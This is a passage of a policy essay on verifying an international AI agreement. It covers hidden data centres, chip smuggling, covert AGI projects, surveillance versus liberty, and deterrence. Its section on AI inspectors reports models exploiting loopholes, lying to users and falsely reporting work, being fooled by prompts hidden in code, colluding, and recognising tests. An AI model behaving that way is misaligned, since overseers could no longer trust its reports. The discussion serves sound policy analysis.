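The 10-megawatt threshold is based largely on a data-centre classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the four was a small university cluster.

Four sites are too few to show that small data centres are undetectable. A program that finds 40% of such sites would still miss all four about 13% of the time. None of the four was between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the results don't show exactly where detection begins to fail.

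False alarms also matter, but Koopmanschap and Barten give no rate for them. A program that wrongly flagged one building in 1,000 would produce 5,000 false alarms in a country with five million commercial buildings, and inspectors would need other evidence to choose which to visit.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single open study. It shows that outsiders can find large sites, and intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller ones. But nobody was trying to hide the sites in the sample. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a government could conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. A site at the top of that range could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about four months, so better evidence about deliberately hidden sites would be especially valuable.

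### How many chips are unaccounted for?

Searchers can also start with sales records. Epoch AI traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and attributed about 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the 4.5 million untraced chips, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The real maximum is probably much lower, since a million H100s in one place would draw about 1,000 megawatts and be very hard to hide.

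But even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI has identified the data centres that house about 15% of the 20.2 million chips. It looked only for large sites and used public sources, so governments with access to company records should do much better. They would still have to match each company's purchases with chips that inspectors could see and count.

Koopmanschap and Barten also don't model how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. Beijing could give Chinese inspectors full access to a company's accounts and show American inspectors different ones. Foreign sales records would help American inspectors count imported chips, but they would also need access to SMIC's factories to count Chinese-made ones.

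### What does smuggling show?

Smuggled chips are a particular problem because smugglers have good reason not to keep records. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) concluded that smuggling was probably large enough to significantly undermine American controls. In The Spectator, Ian Williams describes US indictments over servers containing "billions of dollars" of restricted chips. Smugglers allegedly shipped the servers to front companies in southeast Asia, repackaged them and sent them on to Hong Kong and mainland China. A billion dollars would buy about 29,000 H100s at their launch price.

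In February 2026 a US official said that DeepSeek had obtained Blackwell chips, which are newer than the H100 and which US policy barred from sale to China. The official wouldn't say how the government knew. If the claim is right, some chips get past export controls, and intelligence agencies can sometimes trace them to a particular company.

China's total compute is still very uncertain. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the compute smuggled into China differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, about two-thirds of China's estimated total of two million. If China declared its chips now, American analysts could therefore struggle to tell whether the declaration was complete.

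Smuggling chips past export controls is easier than hiding them once an agreement is in force, though. Many smuggled chips may be in ordinary commercial data centres, where Chinese companies hide them from American customs officials but not from their own government. Beijing could find and declare many of them if it wanted an agreement to work, but if it wanted to cheat, it would already have a supply of poorly documented chips.

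### How much compute could a government hide from Plan A?

Plan A's search would begin with declarations from companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $100 million in the scenario, according to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026). Within a year, governments would account for every company that holds more than 0.001% of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. A site of that size might not stand out in a satellite image, so the declarations would cover some of what satellites miss.

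About 1% of the compute sold still has no known location after this, mostly because smugglers kept no records or owners had retired the chips. Governments later find half of it in data centres they locate by satellite. They offer cash and legal amnesty to anyone who comes forward with the rest.

Published estimates of how much a government could hide differ. Astral Codex Ten says that the search would locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that the United States could therefore be confident of monitoring at least 98.5% of China's. Hamamoto points out that in the scenario itself, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute.

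The scenario's supplement on covert projects instead estimates a range of 0.1% to 1.4% for the share of the world's AI compute that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The range is meant to have an 80% chance of containing the true figure.

Inspectors could see 98.5% of the world's compute and still miss much more than 1.5% of China's. The world now has 17.1 million H100-equivalents, and 1.4% of that is about 240,000, or 12% of China's two million. That is eight times as much as 1.5% of China's compute.

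In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. The supplement's range for a secret project would then be 200,000 to 2.8 million. Its median estimate was 1.5 million when Plan A came out, before allowing for the chance that somebody would find the project. In the branch of the scenario where China tries to build AGI in secret, the project has about 500,000, as a co-author of the plan explained in a discussion of *AI 2040*. That is a third of the median estimate.

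Even the top of the supplement's range may be too low. Epoch AI's middle estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is nearly 4% of the world's current total. Smugglers moved those chips over several years, before any agreement to track them, whereas the supplement assumes one year of diversion. Long negotiations could give a government more than a year to divert chips, which is a good reason to start a chip registry before talks begin.

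### How long would a secret project take?

Astral Codex Ten reports that a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. A reader found this baffling because the scenario has superintelligence arriving in about 2031 without a deal, yet the secret project seems to need until about 2044. The reader asked why one year's work would take more than ten, especially when Plan A makes companies publish their research.

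One author answered that progress depends heavily on compute, and the secret project would have very little of it. Without the deal, about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents would be doing AI research, 200 times as many as the secret project would have.

Plan A uses a detailed model, but a simpler one shows how much the chance of finding a secret project depends on the project's size. Suppose research speed rises with the square root of compute, and an open race with 100 million H100-equivalents would take one year. A project with 1/200 of that compute would then take about 14 years. The last column of the table shows the yearly chance of discovery that would leave a project only a 10% chance of finishing undetected.

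| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of world total | Time to finish | Yearly chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 14 years | 15% |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 8 years | 25% |
| 3 million | 1.5% | 6 years | 32% |

A small project could thus pose fairly little danger to the other country even if agencies had only a modest chance of finding it each year, because they would have many years to try. A larger project would give them less time but would be easier to find.

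The AI Futures Project gives the secret project in the scenario less than a 10% chance of winning, because it would have to both stay hidden and progress fast enough, and concludes that the attempt wouldn't be worthwhile. A reader objected that China might sign the deal and cheat simply to slow the United States down, and so gain something even if the secret project failed. That motive would make an attempt more likely, but it wouldn't make the attempt more likely to succeed. China's own legal projects would also have to slow down.

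The plan predicts that by 2040, better technology such as reliable lie detectors will allow people to be very confident that no secret AGI project exists. Without that technology, it still predicts that somebody would very probably find a project of this size, but with less confidence. Kokotajlo gives such lie detectors about a two-thirds chance of working by that stage of the scenario, so the less certain estimate is the safer one to plan around.

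### What if better methods matter more than chips?

A secret project could use any method published by companies operating legally. The critical essay *AI 2040* quotes a concession in the scenario that AI able to keep learning on the job would be "a huge gift" to covert projects. Plan A is meant to limit this danger by banning some new methods and making most progress come from larger data centres, which a hidden project can't copy.

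A hidden project with half a million H100s could still be a concern, even though it would have only a small share of the world's chips. By one common estimate, the human brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly what an H100 does at half its maximum rate. If somebody found a way to make AI as efficient as the brain, the project could run the equivalent of about 500,000 people.

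Readers of the scenario disagreed about how likely researchers are to discover a way to build superhuman AI on modest hardware. One expected this to happen and wanted governments to restrict the publication of AI research. Another replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on a lot of compute. If that is right, a hidden project would gain much less from published research than a large legal one. But nobody has ruled out that the remaining 10% includes the dangerous discovery, and if it does, the case for Plan A's safety is considerably weaker.

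Friedman raises the more immediate problem that the scenario allows about three years to go from immature prototypes to accounting for nearly all of the world's AI compute. Even with the equipment in place, each country would have to trust the original declarations, the inspectors and the rules for deciding which chips count. An error in the original count would be particularly serious because even perfect tracking of new chips wouldn't correct it.

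### Would a secret project be more dangerous during a halt?

A hidden project would face far less competition during a halt than under Plan A. Kokotajlo imagines that by 2040 a hidden project with 100,000 chips could have improved its methods tenfold or a hundredfold and be a few years from automating AI research. In his scenario, governments would still be arguing about how to restart AI safely.

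A critic in the same discussion argued that governments afraid enough of AI to dismantle the factories that make advanced chips would probably be too afraid to start a secret project. The critic put the chance that spies would uncover one at more than 70%. Someone else replied that fear wouldn't remove the temptation, because each country could still gain power by building more capable AI than the agreement allowed.

 

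The project would also lose chips as they aged. The critic says AI chips mostly break after about five years of use. If half of them failed every five years, a project that began with 100,000 would have 25,000 left after ten, and it couldn't buy replacements once the factories had closed. Another participant expects hidden compute to shrink also because new managers take over, employees change their minds and governments offer to buy the chips back.

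A secret AI would also need a way to turn its intelligence into power. The critic argues that in a world without advanced chips or many robots, its owner would have to build factories and drones that other countries could see. Under Plan A, millions of robots and enormous data centres would already exist, and a secret AI that was cleverer than the legal ones might help its owner seize them. So although a halt would make it easier for a small project to get ahead, the project would probably find it harder to use its lead quickly.

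## What could AI-aided surveillance add, and what would it cost in liberty?

Even if satellites can't see a secret AGI project, buying its chips, paying its staff and running its experiments would leave records. AI could search those records far more cheaply than human analysts can. The number of people governments watch would mostly determine what they find and how much liberty is lost. The table ranks five levels of surveillance from narrowest to broadest.

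| Level | Who comes under watch | What it could catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and factories | Chipmakers, large buyers and data-centre owners | Diverted or undeclared chips | Chips sold before tracking began |
| Money and trade | Companies and many bank customers | Front companies, large rentals of compute, unusual hiring | Projects that a state pays for secretly |
| Researchers | Thousands to tens of thousands of specialists | Banned experiments, recruitment for a secret project | People not on the list, and AI that does research itself |
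| Users of AI | Anyone who sends requests to a monitored data centre | Use of a legal model for banned work | Models running on hidden chips |
| Whole populations | Everybody | Small groups working in private | Projects run by the government that does the watching |

### Chips and money

Governments already do some of the narrowest kind of surveillance. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and helped with parts of Plan A, describes the US rules of January 2026 in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. When the Trump administration allowed some chip sales to China, it required chipmakers to check who their customers were, as banks do, and to show that those customers checked their own customers. Chipmakers must also certify that the chips will be physically secure and let an outside laboratory test their performance. Customers must promise not to disclose the weights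 of any AI trained on the chips without informing the US government.

AI could make such checks cheaper by comparing invoices, shipping papers and company registers in many languages. It might, for example, flag a trading firm that had bought 2,000 servers but had no building to put them in. But records don't stop cheating unless somebody acts on them. American drug companies shipped about 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills between 2006 and 2012, during an epidemic of addiction, even though a government database recorded the shipments.

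Tracking financial transactions affects many more people and has a discouraging record. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in 2023. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities worldwide seized less than 1% of the criminal money moving through the financial system. Better software could sort the reports faster, but a government hiding its own project could pay for it from a secret budget and tell its banks not to examine the payments.

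### Twenty-eight ways to check on researchers

A halt like the one MIRI proposes would ban some research as well as large training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to gain confidence that people are obeying such a ban. Eight are aimed at secret projects and 12 at organisations that have declared themselves. Five cover the use of declared chips, and three are meant to keep dangerous models and methods from spreading.

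Research is hard to detect because it needs little equipment. About half of the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, or around 10²¹ FLOP. Eight H100s running at half their maximum rate could do that much computation in about 35 hours. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small, so inspectors would have to rely largely on people and documents.

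Whistleblowers are the first option for detecting secret projects. The US stock-market regulator pays them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Inspectors could also interview researchers, as they can interview staff at chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Intelligence agencies could search financial records for unusual hiring, and network activity and door-entry logs could show whether a researcher was secretly working a second job.

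International judges could issue search warrants at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but no country has ever used that right. Governments may also hesitate to demand AI inspections, because a mistaken accusation could embarrass them.

At declared companies, full-time inspectors could work on site, as regulators have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Researchers could register their plans in advance, which would make it harder for a cheat to claim a misunderstanding. Several employees from different divisions could also sign a statement that no banned work was under way. That would be cheap, but Scher concedes that it wouldn't work against a highly competent cheat.

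AI would help most with reading code, experiment logs and messages. According to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data. Inspectors might need little more than permission to read these records. They could also check the code of every large training run for methods that nobody had published before the ban. A secret project that found a better method on eight chips would then struggle to use it on a large monitored cluster.

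Most of the evidence for these methods comes from other fields, since no government has tried to enforce a ban on AI research. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would by itself cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this speculative. The estimate seems more plausible for companies and universities than for a government that has decided to cheat.

Whistleblowing is unusual in being both one of the most useful methods and one of the least intrusive. But it depends on people who know the secret. Suppose each member of a project has a 1% chance of reporting it each year, independently of the others. With 1,000 staff, somebody would almost certainly report it within a year. With 20 staff and AI doing the rest of the work, the chance would be only 18%.

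### Why screening a million people goes wrong

A screening system that is 99% accurate can still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags. Suppose a government screens a million researchers, of whom 100 are doing banned work. The system catches 99 of them, but it also flags 1% of the 999,900 innocent people, which is about 10,000. Only about one in 100 of the people flagged is guilty. If each case took an investigator a week, 200 investigators would need a year to investigate everyone flagged.

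A smaller pool helps a great deal, provided that it still contains the guilty people.

| Researchers screened | Violators flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 99 | 99 | 50% |

This favours watching the relatively few people who can advance frontier AI. Scher estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands of them, while a list that included all software engineers and chip-company employees would run to tens of millions. A second, independent check of equal accuracy would also reduce the number of innocent people in the first row from 9,999 to about 100.

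Real screening can be much less than 99% accurate. In 2003 the US National Research Council considered a hypothetical polygraph test of 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies. Even on fairly generous assumptions about its accuracy, a test set to catch eight of the spies would also fail almost 1,600 loyal employees. Scher suggests using polygraph results only as a reason to investigate further, but researchers who failed might still lose their jobs.

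A commenter on *A system overview* worries that AI inspectors would flag so much harmless work that a cheating data-centre owner could persuade the other side to dismiss a real violation as another false alarm. An agreement would therefore need to set in advance how many alarms are normal, as it would for the technical checks on declared data centres.

### What people ask AI to do

If existing models stayed in use during a halt, people could use them for banned research. Classifiers, AI programs that sort text into categories, could check every request and answer and flag the suspicious ones. Many AI companies already do this to catch prohibited uses. Scher thinks companies could fairly easily screen for AI research too, but would find it much harder to prove to a foreign inspector that they were screening everything.

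Users could also disguise their requests. Since a model takes few chips to run, screening would give strong assurance only if it covered nearly every relevant cluster.

In February 2026 a mass shooter killed eight people in Canada. Alexander recounts that OpenAI had banned the killer's ChatGPT account months earlier over posts about gun violence. About a dozen employees had reportedly debated whether to tell the police, but the company decided the posts didn't meet its threshold for a credible and imminent threat. The screening flagged the killer, but employees still had to guess whether the user would become violent. The case doesn't show how well such screening works overall, because the same filters may have flagged thousands of people who never meant to hurt anyone.

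### Bostrom's case for watching everybody

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes the best-known argument for near-total surveillance. Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been good or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and a battery. If even one person in a million wanted to use such a weapon, that would be about 8,300 people today.

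Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps advancing while three present conditions persist, devastation will at some point become extremely likely. First, governments can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. Second, countries have no reliable way of solving global problems together. Third, people's motives vary so much that somebody would probably use a terrible weapon, even if doing so would greatly harm them.

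One remedy Bostrom describes is a "high-tech panopticon". Everyone would wear a necklace with cameras and microphones, AI would interpret the recordings, and officers would step in if the AI detected something dangerous. If this cost $140 per person a year, the system could cover the world for less than 1% of global output. Bostrom accepts that it could make tyranny easier. He treats his argument as one reason for much stronger policing and global government, and accepts that other reasons might outweigh it.

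Alexander estimates that AI output becomes about 98% cheaper each year, a 40-fold drop in price. At that rate, if using AI to read one person's messages cost $100 this year, it would cost $2.50 next year. Cameras, networks and officers wouldn't become cheaper nearly as quickly, but the cost of reading messages would no longer limit government surveillance.

Bostrom's argument would apply to AGI if a small group could build it on ordinary computers. As long as building AGI takes many thousands of specialised chips, governments can monitor the chips instead of people. MIRI supports a research ban partly to prevent AGI from becoming possible with fewer or more ordinary chips. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor all consumer computers and think it would be morally undesirable to try.

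Near-total surveillance is also poorly suited to enforcing an agreement between the US and China. The most likely serious violator is one of the two governments, which wouldn't report itself. American agencies might learn something by hacking China's surveillance system, but a Chinese project could exempt its own staff from monitoring.

Some of Bostrom's critics fear the remedy more than the danger. The economist Bryan Caplan had already warned in 2008 that a totalitarian world government might last indefinitely, because there would be no free countries where its subjects could see people living better. Others prefer to invest in defence. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants faster progress on measures such as secure software and protection against pandemics, as thezvi reports. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, perhaps with biological weapons,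 may always be cheaper than defending against them, and that even a good defence may come too late.

There is also little evidence that mass surveillance finds rare plots. For years after 2001, the US National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. A government privacy board reported in 2014 that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation into a terrorist threat to the United States. Modern AI could analyse such records far better, but false alarms would remain a problem. A 99% accurate screen of the world's population would wrongly flag about 83 million people.

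### AI inspectors that keep secrets

An AI inspector would read secret material in a sealed room and report only whether it found a violation. This addresses the old conflict between transparency and security in arms control. An operator can also erase the AI's memory after each job, which is impossible with a human inspector.

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) sets three conditions for this: the model must keep nothing from one job to the next, strict controls must limit what goes in and out, and both parties must have good reason to trust its answers. A model used as an inspector under an AI agreement might read a company's code and report only that it contained a new training algorithm.

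Arms controllers have tried similar ideas with simpler machines. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries could photograph each other's territory only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution, as *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes. Researchers have also designed ways to prove that a nuclear warhead is genuine without revealing its design. According to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), these methods often need specialised hardware and rely on a limited set of one-time measurements.

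Very short reports would protect large secrets much better than small ones. If the inspector can answer only yes or no and makes 1,000 checks a day, it can leak at most 1,000 bits a day, so leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 22 million years. An encryption key often has only 256 bits, which a dishonest inspector could leak in about six hours by choosing its answers to spell out the key.

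Someone would have to train the AI inspector, and rivals have rarely left inspections to outsiders. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* examined 61 checking mechanisms in two-party agreements and found that the parties inspected each other in 58 of them. If the United States and China followed that pattern, each would train its own AI to inspect the other's data centres.

China would want to examine the American model for hidden instructions before letting it read anything. But if China had the model's weights, it could privately test ways of disguising its activities until it found one that fooled the model. If the two countries trained one model together, each could suspect the other of tampering with the training data, and either could still search the finished model for weaknesses.

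The behaviour of existing models gives both countries another reason to doubt an AI inspector. Scher and colleagues noted in 2025 that leading models tended to exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to their users, despite developers' efforts to prevent this. An inspector that did this might report that it had read 10,000 files after skimming 1,000. Scher and colleagues also noted that it was fairly easy to word a request so that a model broke its developer's rules. A company might therefore hide text in its code that tricked the inspector into approving it.

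Inspectors that worked together might also imitate each other's cheating. Governments could reduce that risk by keeping them apart, so that no inspector sees what another has done. Each country could also bring its own inspector to the same sealed room and refer any disagreement to people. Governments could plant known violations among the real files and count how many the inspectors missed, but Scher notes that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which limits this check.

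Even with AI inspectors, people would have to decide what to do about the findings. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* argues that Plan A is much better at producing evidence than at making leaders act on it. An official who wants the agreement to survive can call a hidden cluster an accounting error. For the next few years, it would be risky to let AI inspectors clear a company on their own, and they would probably be most useful for choosing which files human inspectors should examine.

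### Would Plan A create a surveillance state?

Under Plan A, chip factories, large buyers and data centres would have to register with the government and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. Alexander compares these rules with American controls on medicines such as Xanax and Adderall, which also require manufacturers and pharmacies to register and secure their stocks. The drug rules annoy doctors and patients and sometimes contribute to shortages, but he doesn't think they have made the country a dystopia. He expects the chip rules to raise prices by perhaps a few percent and to make the industry one of the most heavily regulated in the United States.

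Under Plan A, people would keep their laptops. Alexander cites its estimate that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers, linked together, which no government could arrange secretly. If production of such devices were on course to double, Plan A suggests limiting it through tradable permits or redesigning the chips so that they couldn't train AI. Redesigning the chips would also restrict liberty somewhat, because people could no longer decide what their computers run.

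The comparison with medicines works well for factories but leaves out what happens inside the data centres. Controls on Xanax don't give anyone access to patients' conversations. The critical essay *AI 2040* objects that Plan A would give governments physical access to the readable text of nearly everything people ask AI to do. Almost the whole economy runs on AI in the scenario, so that text would include business plans, legal advice and election campaigns.

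Plan A would preserve some privacy. Its supplement, *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, divides AI use into three levels of risk. AI that does AI research would run only at closely watched research sites. For dangerous work, such as building robots or studying engineered pandemics, data centres would have to keep records. Everything else, including most chatbots and office work, could run with "zero data retention", meaning the company stores neither the questions nor the answers. Only models behind the frontier could have this protection in full, and misuse filters would still screen users' questions.

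The plan caps full privacy protection at 100,000 H100-equivalents of computing worldwide. Another 100 million could run with a weaker, probabilistic form of privacy, and 100 billion with none. The essay's critic calculates that the fully private share would be about one millionth of the total.

Even that small share could support some private conversation. If each H100-equivalent produced 1,000 tokens a second, the private machines could give everyone on Earth about 1,000 tokens a day, or roughly 750 words. That would be enough to ask a medical question in confidence but not to run a business, and the answer would come from an older model.

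The plan also has no way to enforce its privacy terms. Each country could cripple the other's AI industry for cheating on the compute limits, but neither would face a penalty for secretly storing its own citizens' conversations. The critic expects governments to drop the privacy terms because the rest of the plan would work without them.

A Plan A co-author replied that surveillance would be even worse in most alternatives, where fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would see less of how companies trained it. The co-author added that Plan A would "still work OK" with much more private computing. This significant concession suggests that the cap isn't essential to the deal.

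Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, made a related objection that the plan's monitoring is meant to catch countries that break the deal and does little to prevent abuse by governments that keep it. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project answers that the US government can already look inside data centres, and that Plan A would let the public and foreign governments see what only officials see now. A commenter replied that a government exercising such powers today uses up political capital and might lose in court. The commenter is probably right that this matters, because permanent monitoring equipment would make it much easier for a government to look, even if its legal powers stayed the same.

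Better engineering could remove part of the problem. Some designs for checking declared data centres use network devices that give foreign inspectors only hashes, which would leave the text with its owner. But the owner's own government could still demand the text, so Americans would need strong protection in domestic law whatever the treaty said about Chinese inspectors.

Restricting research also raises a question of free speech. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, a reader wanted to punish researchers who spread new methods, even by telling a colleague. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that this might have some benefits but would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI. MIRI's treaty would restrict research more than Plan A would. Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty's tracking of researchers and central control of chips could help an authoritarian government.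 They still think the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence.

How people weigh these losses of liberty depends partly on what they expect from AI. In an exchange quoted by thezvi, the writer Ramez Naam says Plan A violates at least the spirit of the constitutional rights to free speech and freedom from unreasonable searches. He also doubts that AI can improve itself fast enough to justify such measures. Buterin says opposing the plan makes sense if AI is an ordinary technology, but not if superintelligence is likely by 2030. He doesn't know which is true and suggests agreeing now on warning signs that would make both camps reconsider.

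### The ban on new open-weight models

Plan A would stop companies from releasing new open-weight models after 2030. People could keep the ones they had, and nobody would search their computers. Alexander considers the ban a real loss of freedom. The ban would also make the privacy problem worse, since running a model on your own machine is the surest way to keep a conversation private, and the models people already had would soon fall far behind newer ones.

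The case for banning the release of open-weight models is that a release is permanent. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that developers can't recall an open-weight model and that users can get around its safeguards with further training. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model can block that ability the same day.

Plan A would require companies to publish their research instead. Anyone with enough compute could then train a similar model, and the AI Futures Project predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute. Alexander is less confident. A government could adopt the ban without the publishing rule, and it could also order foreign companies to block its citizens from using their models.

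The AI Futures Project argues that people can tell more easily from published training code than from weights whether a company has given its AI a hidden agenda. It also says that removing the safeguards from a finished model takes much less compute than training a new one from published code. A commenter preferred weights for checking a model for misbehaviour, because researchers have more tools for studying them. One of the project's authors then admitted that their response had been somewhat misleading, since most of the training data would stay secret.

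The author who was willing to allow more private computing also said that the plan would work without the open-weight ban. For instance, governments could permit the release of models that are a few years behind the frontier and have passed safety tests. This would restore some privacy at a modest risk, although a covert project could use those models too.

### What would protect people in an authoritarian state?

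Most safeguards against abuse rely on somebody who can say no to the government. After Edward Snowden revealed the American phone-records programme in 2013, newspapers reported on it, an appeals court ruled in 2015 that it was illegal, and Congress ended bulk collection in that form, though by then the programme had run for more than a decade.

China has no independent courts or free press to play this part. Its constitution protects the privacy of correspondence but makes an exception for state security and criminal investigations, and its 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to assist intelligence work. A Chinese AI company that promised zero data retention could hardly refuse an order to break that promise. A commenter on *AI 2040* asks why China would agree to Plan A rather than the same plan without the privacy terms.

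An agreement could ban the secret storage of users' conversations and let inspectors look for copies. But American officials would then be policing how China treats its own citizens, which its government would almost certainly reject. The United States might not insist on the ban, because it would care far more about hidden chips than about the privacy of people in China. So Chinese users would probably get only the protection their own government chose to give them.

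The methods for checking on researchers would face the same difficulty. A Chinese engineer who told foreign inspectors about a secret laboratory could be charged with espionage, and a promise of asylum wouldn't help much if the engineer couldn't leave the country. Beijing could also use a treaty list of high-risk researchers to stop scientists from travelling or to punish critics. Scher warns that governments could misuse many of the 28 methods for political repression.

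These dangers are a reason to start with the narrowest surveillance that would work. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University calls for independent checks that don't expose model weights or trade secrets. The Chinese police would gain very little from chip counts and factory inspections, but a great deal from a system that made every conversation with an AI readable, and they could keep using that system after the agreement had ended.

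## What would deter a country from breaking the agreement?

The risk of being caught by inspectors or spies deters a country from cheating only if it expects cheating to leave it worse off. Its decision depends on how much it values the agreement, how likely it is to be caught, and how others would respond.

### How rewards, detection and punishment combine

In the earlier example of a race, an agreement was worth 60 to each country and winning was worth 100. Suppose that a secret AGI project carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, which is worth 0. A country that cheats undetected can expect 90. If others catch it, they stop the project and punish the country, leaving it with 20.

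If the chance of detection is d, cheating is worth 90 × (1 − d) + 20 × d, or 90 − 70d. This falls below 60, the value of keeping the agreement, once d exceeds 30/70, or about 43%. The table shows how this threshold changes if shared gains from AI raise the agreement's value to 75, or if a harsher punishment leaves a country caught cheating with nothing.

| Value of the agreement | Value left after punishment | Detection needed to deter cheating |
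|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 43% |
| 75 | 20 | 21% |
| 60 | 0 | 33% |
| 75 | 0 | 17% |

Adding 15 points of reward for compliance halves the chance of detection needed to deter cheating, while adding 20 points of punishment reduces it by less than a quarter. Reward has the larger effect because a country that complies is certain to receive all of it, while punishment depends on cheating being caught.

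The calculation's main assumption is that an undetected secret project always succeeds. Plan A puts the chance of success much lower, and *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, by one of its co-authors, puts the risk that a covert project would overtake the legal ones at around 20%. If an undetected project succeeded only 20% of the time and otherwise left the country with the 60 from the agreement, undetected cheating would be worth 66. A 13% chance of detection would then be enough to deter it.

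The 43% is the chance of detection over the project's whole life. If a project needed 14 years, as in the earlier estimate for 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents, a 4% chance of discovery each year would be enough to reach 43%.

Other assumptions make deterrence look easier than it is. The example assumes that others always punish the cheating they detect. If they punished only half the violations they detected and let the rest succeed, the chance of detection would have to exceed 86% to deter cheating. If they punished fewer than 43%, even perfect detection wouldn't be enough. The example also assumes that the rival is complying. A country that suspected its rival of cheating would expect less than 60 from staying loyal, so it would be harder to deter.

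### A ladder of responses

Governments would probably respond to a violation with the mildest measure that might work. The measures other countries could take against the United States are quite different from those they could take against China.

| Response | Against the United States | Against China | Against a third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | China | The United States | Either power |
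| Loss of benefits | China, mainly by ending its own restraint | The United States, by ending its restraint and any shared access or payments | Both powers |
| Chip embargo | Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan | The United States and its allies, though China makes some chips itself | The United States and its allies, if China also stops its exports |
| Economic sanctions | China, mainly through rare-earth metals | The United States, Europe and Japan | Nearly everyone, if the two powers agree |
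| Sabotage | China | The United States | Either power |
| Military force | China, at the risk of nuclear war | The United States, at the same risk | Either power, unless the country has nuclear weapons or a strong protector |

The United States has the advantage in economic penalties, because it and its allies control most of the chip supply chain and much of the world's trade is in dollars. China's best economic weapon is its hold on the supply of rare-earth metals. When it restricted rare-earth exports in 2025, some Western carmakers had to pause production. America's allies could do more damage to the American AI industry than China could, but they rely on American military protection.

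A chip embargo would slow a country that planned to expand a secret project over several years, but it would do little against one that had filled a hidden data centre with chips before anybody noticed. Sanctions have a mixed record against determined governments. The UN Security Council imposed them on North Korea after its first nuclear test in 2006, and North Korea kept its weapons. The Council couldn't sanction the United States or China, since each has a veto.

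The draft MIRI treaty sets out most of these steps. If the accuser isn't satisfied with the accused country's explanation, it can ask for a challenge inspection. Once the Executive Council approves, the accused country has 24 hours to let inspectors in, and officials can search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. No country would have to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year. If the council finds a violation, it can demand extra monitoring, order the country to give up chips or call for sanctions. But the council needs consensus to approve even the inspection, so China and the United States could each block one on its own territory.

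As a last resort, Scher and colleagues would allow "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in an emergency, a country would first have to try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa bans. It would need credible evidence that someone was working towards superintelligence. It couldn't use the attack to take territory or change a government, and it would have to announce what it was attacking and what would make it stop. The other members would promise not to treat such an attack as aggression or retaliate for it, a promise that would be hard for the country under attack to keep.

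Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the 1998 bombing of Iraq, the 2025 strikes on Iran and Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, so these precedents are more relevant to a third country than to China or the United States.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

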